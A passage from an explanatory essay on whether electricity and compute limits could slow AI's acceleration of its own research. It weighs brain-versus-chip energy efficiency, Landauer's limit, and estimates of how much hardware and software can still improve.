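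Scarce compute can also weaken the loop. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, half of it for thinking and programming and half for running experiments on a fixed number of chips. AI researchers that think and program instantly would cut the project to five weeks, but adding more of them would not shorten it further. If they could learn the same thing from much smaller experiments, the number of chips would no longer hold them back. Economists call research labor and compute complements in the first case and substitutes in the second. Cunningham and colleagues cite an inconclusive attempt to measure which case is closer to the truth.

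AI systems that do research also need chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If the power supply is fixed, each chip used to run these systems is unavailable for experiments.

During an electricity shortage, AI would probably keep speeding up research that needs few experiments, such as making existing programs run faster. Those gains are limited, since a program that already uses half of a chip's potential can at most double in speed. Scarce compute is more likely to stop AI from accelerating its own progress if the important discoveries need large training runs. A shortage would also interrupt a slower feedback loop, in which revenue from better models pays for more chips.

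The newest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

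Tom Davidson, who studies this feedback loop at the research group Forethought, thinks the result rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he adds that compute could still become a bottleneck later, the version of the argument he had always found most plausible. Compute kept growing throughout the period METR studied, so the finding doesn't show how much AI would accelerate research if that growth stopped.

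Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within a year. In that case, a power shortage in 2028 would come too late to delay it. If compute becomes a bottleneck first, the same shortage could delay AI progress by a year or more.

### Would superintelligence need too much energy?

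Some people think energy rules out superintelligence altogether, at least with today's kind of chips. The neuroscientists Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, estimate its power needs with a simple product:

*power needed = power of one brain × efficiency gap × number of people to match × margin of superiority*

Stiefel and Coggan assume that a human brain uses 12 watts. They estimate the efficiency gap between brains and computers from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in great biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts, so a human brain with 100 billion neurons would take 2.7 gigawatts. The simulation also ran about 30,000 times slower than a real brain. They conclude that brains are 27 trillion times more efficient than computers. They then assume that a superintelligence must outthink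 all 8 billion people by a factor of three, because a human brain is three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

The result is about 8 × 10^24 watts, trillions of times the generating capacity of the United States. Even a machine that had to outdo only one person would need almost 10^15 watts, about 800 times US capacity. The calculation mistakenly treats 2.7 GW as 900 million times 12 watts, when it is 225 million times, but correcting this only divides the results by four.

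The weak point in Stiefel and Coggan's argument is the assumption that equal intelligence requires as much computation as a detailed simulation of a brain. They accept that a machine need not copy the brain's biology, but they reduce the computation only 1,000-fold to allow for this and insist that "clever codes" cannot replace the rest. By their main estimate, matching one brain would take 324,000 GW. If that were right, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, at about 30 GW, would together have less than a ten-thousandth of one person's ability.

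Current systems do far better than that. Besides the day-long software tasks in METR's tests, Genewein and colleagues list an AI proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. Stiefel and Coggan had said that success in "limited domains" would not count as evidence of human-level intelligence, and AI still has trouble with some things that people find easy. But planning and correcting a day of programming uses much of what they meant by intelligence, and AI does it with vastly less power than their equation predicts it would need.

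A server with eight Blackwell Ultras would draw about 22 kilowatts, including cooling and other overheads. If one AI agent had the server to itself, it would use 1,900 times as much power as a brain. The gap in the equation is 14 billion times larger than that. In practice, a server usually handles many users at once. A chatbot answer that uses 1 watt-hour takes as much energy as a brain uses in five minutes.

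*Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* notes that the brain runs on about 20 watts, less than a millionth of the power of the largest supercomputer. Training Grok 4 took about 100,000 times as much energy as a brain running at 12 watts uses in 30 years. But a company can copy a trained model onto as many chips as it can power, while every person has to learn from the beginning.

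The requirement to match 8 billion people is also hard to justify. Much of what people think about overlaps, and a machine could be far better than the best scientists without reproducing all that thinking.

### Landauer's limit and the brain

A more careful argument starts from the physics of computation. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

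*minimum energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2*

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. Ordinary computers erase bits all the time. For example, a chip that adds two 8-bit numbers and keeps only the 8-bit answer erases eight bits.

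Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher and blogger, argues in *Brain Efficiency* that practical computers need much more energy than this minimum. Storing a bit reliably takes about 50 times as much, and sending signals along wires uses more. Brains do many of their calculations with slightly noisy analog signals, each of which needs thousands of charged particles. Adding up these energy requirements, Cannell finds that the brain is probably within a factor of about ten of the best possible efficiency for its size. He thinks chips are within a factor of 10 to 100 of their own practical limits.

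If this is right, an AI that matched a person would already have used up most of the possible gains in hardware efficiency, so it could not become a million times more capable overnight on the same chips. Cannell was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk who expects a sudden takeoff and has claimed that the brain is about a million times less efficient than physics allows.

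*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, disputes his physics. A computer can use a lot of energy to store a bit reliably, then recover most of it when erasing the bit. Moving information requires no minimum amount of energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally could take as little as 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 in Cannell's analog estimate. Cannell answered that he meant only conventional computers, which turn all the energy they use into heat, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. The remaining dispute is whether anyone, including a very capable AI, could build computers that recover most of that energy.

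Even if Cannell is right about hardware, AI does not have to be as efficient as a brain to be useful. If an AI worker as capable as a person needed a kilowatt, its electricity would cost about $700 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and 30 GW would run 30 million of them. Companies could also build more chips. Broadcom alone shipped nearly a million AI chips in a single quarter of 2026, though Cannell had objected in the discussion of the reply that Nvidia did not yet make a million high-end chips a year. The new chips would still need power, so a takeoff that depended on more hardware would still have to wait for turbines and grid connections.

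An electricity shortage would not slow a takeoff through better software, and Cannell says his argument about software is weaker. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), Forethought's Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate how much room is left for each kind of improvement, using methods they call rough.

| | Possible increase in effective compute |
|---|---|
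| Better software | about 10 trillion-fold |
| Better chips of the present kind | about 200-fold |
| Better chips, up to Landauer's limit | about 3 million-fold |
| More chips, with solar power on Earth | about 300,000-fold |

They calculate the figure for Landauer's limit by assuming that a simple 8-bit calculation erases about ten bits. One joule could then power 3 × 10^19 calculations, while today's chips do about 10^13 per joule. Their 200-fold limit for conventional chips is close to Cannell's, so the two sides mostly agree about that hardware.

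The software estimate is much less certain. It starts from a guess that a person's brain does about 10^24 calculations while growing up, and that a future AI model would need 10^29 to train. Davidson and colleagues treat that 100,000-fold gap as room for improvement, then add more because people learn from poor data and evolution did not produce the best possible brain. Recent leading models took only about 10^26 calculations to train. Starting from that figure would shrink the estimate 1,000-fold, but still leave room for a 10 billion-fold improvement.

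The same guess about the brain gives another check on Stiefel and Coggan. If a 12-watt brain does 10^24 calculations in 30 years, it does about 9 × 10^13 calculations per joule. That is only nine times as many as today's chips do, though estimates of the brain's computing power could easily be wrong by a factor of 100.

If chips became 40% more efficient each year, they would take about 16 years to achieve the 200-fold improvement and about 44 years to reach Landauer's limit. To stay on trend through 2030, they need to become only about four times as efficient as they are now.
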